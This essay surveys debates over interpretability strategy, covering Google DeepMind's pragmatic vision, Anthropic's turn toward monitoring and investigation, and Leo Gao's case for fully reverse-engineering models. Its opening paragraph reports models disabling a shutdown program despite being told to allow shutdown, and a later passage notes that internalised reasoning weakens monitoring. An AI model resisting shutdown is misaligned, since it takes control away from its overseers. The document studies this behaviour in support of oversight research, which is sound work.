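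Researchers can sometimes solve such tasks without looking inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems but would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. This is good evidence that Gemini was confused, but not that every model is, because some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

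One reader of the post objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to continue it, but thinks the field already does more of it than its value justifies. That claim is hard to check, and the team says it can't easily tell how many people are working on full reverse-engineering.

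### Anthropic's shift towards monitoring and investigation

Anthropic's team explained a similar shift a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3. According to Lindsey (2026), the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by decomposing them into readable parts. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research, including new ways to describe how models think at different levels of detail.

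One reason is that written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model does more of its work internally, a monitor has to read more from its activations.

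Another reason is that real incidents, including the break-ins, have increased demand for investigations. Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of the context influenced it. Researchers can try to answer these questions without a complete description of the model.

These reasons support doing other work first, but they don't imply that full decomposition is impossible. They also don't mean that Anthropic has abandoned Amodei's goal for 2027, since a method could detect most problems without explaining everything else in the model. Such a method would still need to detect kinds of problems it hasn't been tested on, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not included an exercise like the one in which Mythos 5 misbehaved.

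### The case for full understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay. Gao compares partial methods to looking for a bug by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information and may mislead the programmer. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the running program, can expose several mistaken assumptions at once.

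Gao also argues that if researchers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Knowing why it works gives them a better chance of predicting which changes to a model would break it. This is an answer to Google DeepMind's emphasis on early results, because a method that works on today's models could fail on later ones without warning.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares the name circuit in GPT-2 small with the circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models. The name circuit's attention heads have 64 channels each, 1,664 in total. The newer circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons for tasks of roughly similar complexity, and a person can often understand one fully in a day.

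The circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test than the one used for the name circuit. OpenAI replaced everything outside them with averages from the model's whole training text. The name circuit's test used averages from similar sentences, which contain much more information about the task.

Gao acknowledges that the comparison favours the new circuits because OpenAI trained the models specifically to have simple circuits. Gao expects that researchers could extend the approach to existing models, but this is still a guess. Neurons and connections chosen at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Every current method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of. Gao treats this as a reason to keep improving the measures and the methods together, and hopes to produce a readable equivalent of GPT-1, an early OpenAI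 language model.

A commenter on the essay doubted that the goal is attainable even for a single answer. To be certain of the explanation for one answer, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes it, which again requires knowing the whole network. An approximate explanation avoids this problem, but then it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one. This is a good objection to demanding certainty, but it is less persuasive against Gao's practical argument, because a debugger is useful even to a programmer who hasn't read every line of the program.

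Anthropic researchers have also continued to work on reading whole networks. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer model, hoping eventually to read a network's weights like a computer program. They wanted to identify "interference weights", which are connections between readable parts that are useless or even harmful to the model.

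Such connections can arise because many features share the same running sum. A component that reads one feature can then also pick up part of another's signal, as in the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*. If the other feature is never active when that component matters, the connection has no effect, but someone who reads only the weights could mistake it for part of a circuit. Turner and colleagues score each connection by how much it affects the model's output and whether it improves the predictions. If researchers could reliably identify interference weights, they could remove them and read the simpler network that remains.

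Another commenter on Gao's essay suggested judging this research by what it might achieve with ten years of effort and a great deal of help from AI. Cammarata also proposes using AI agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale people couldn't manage. This could make tracing much less laborious, but researchers would still need tests to distinguish correct accounts from merely convincing ones.
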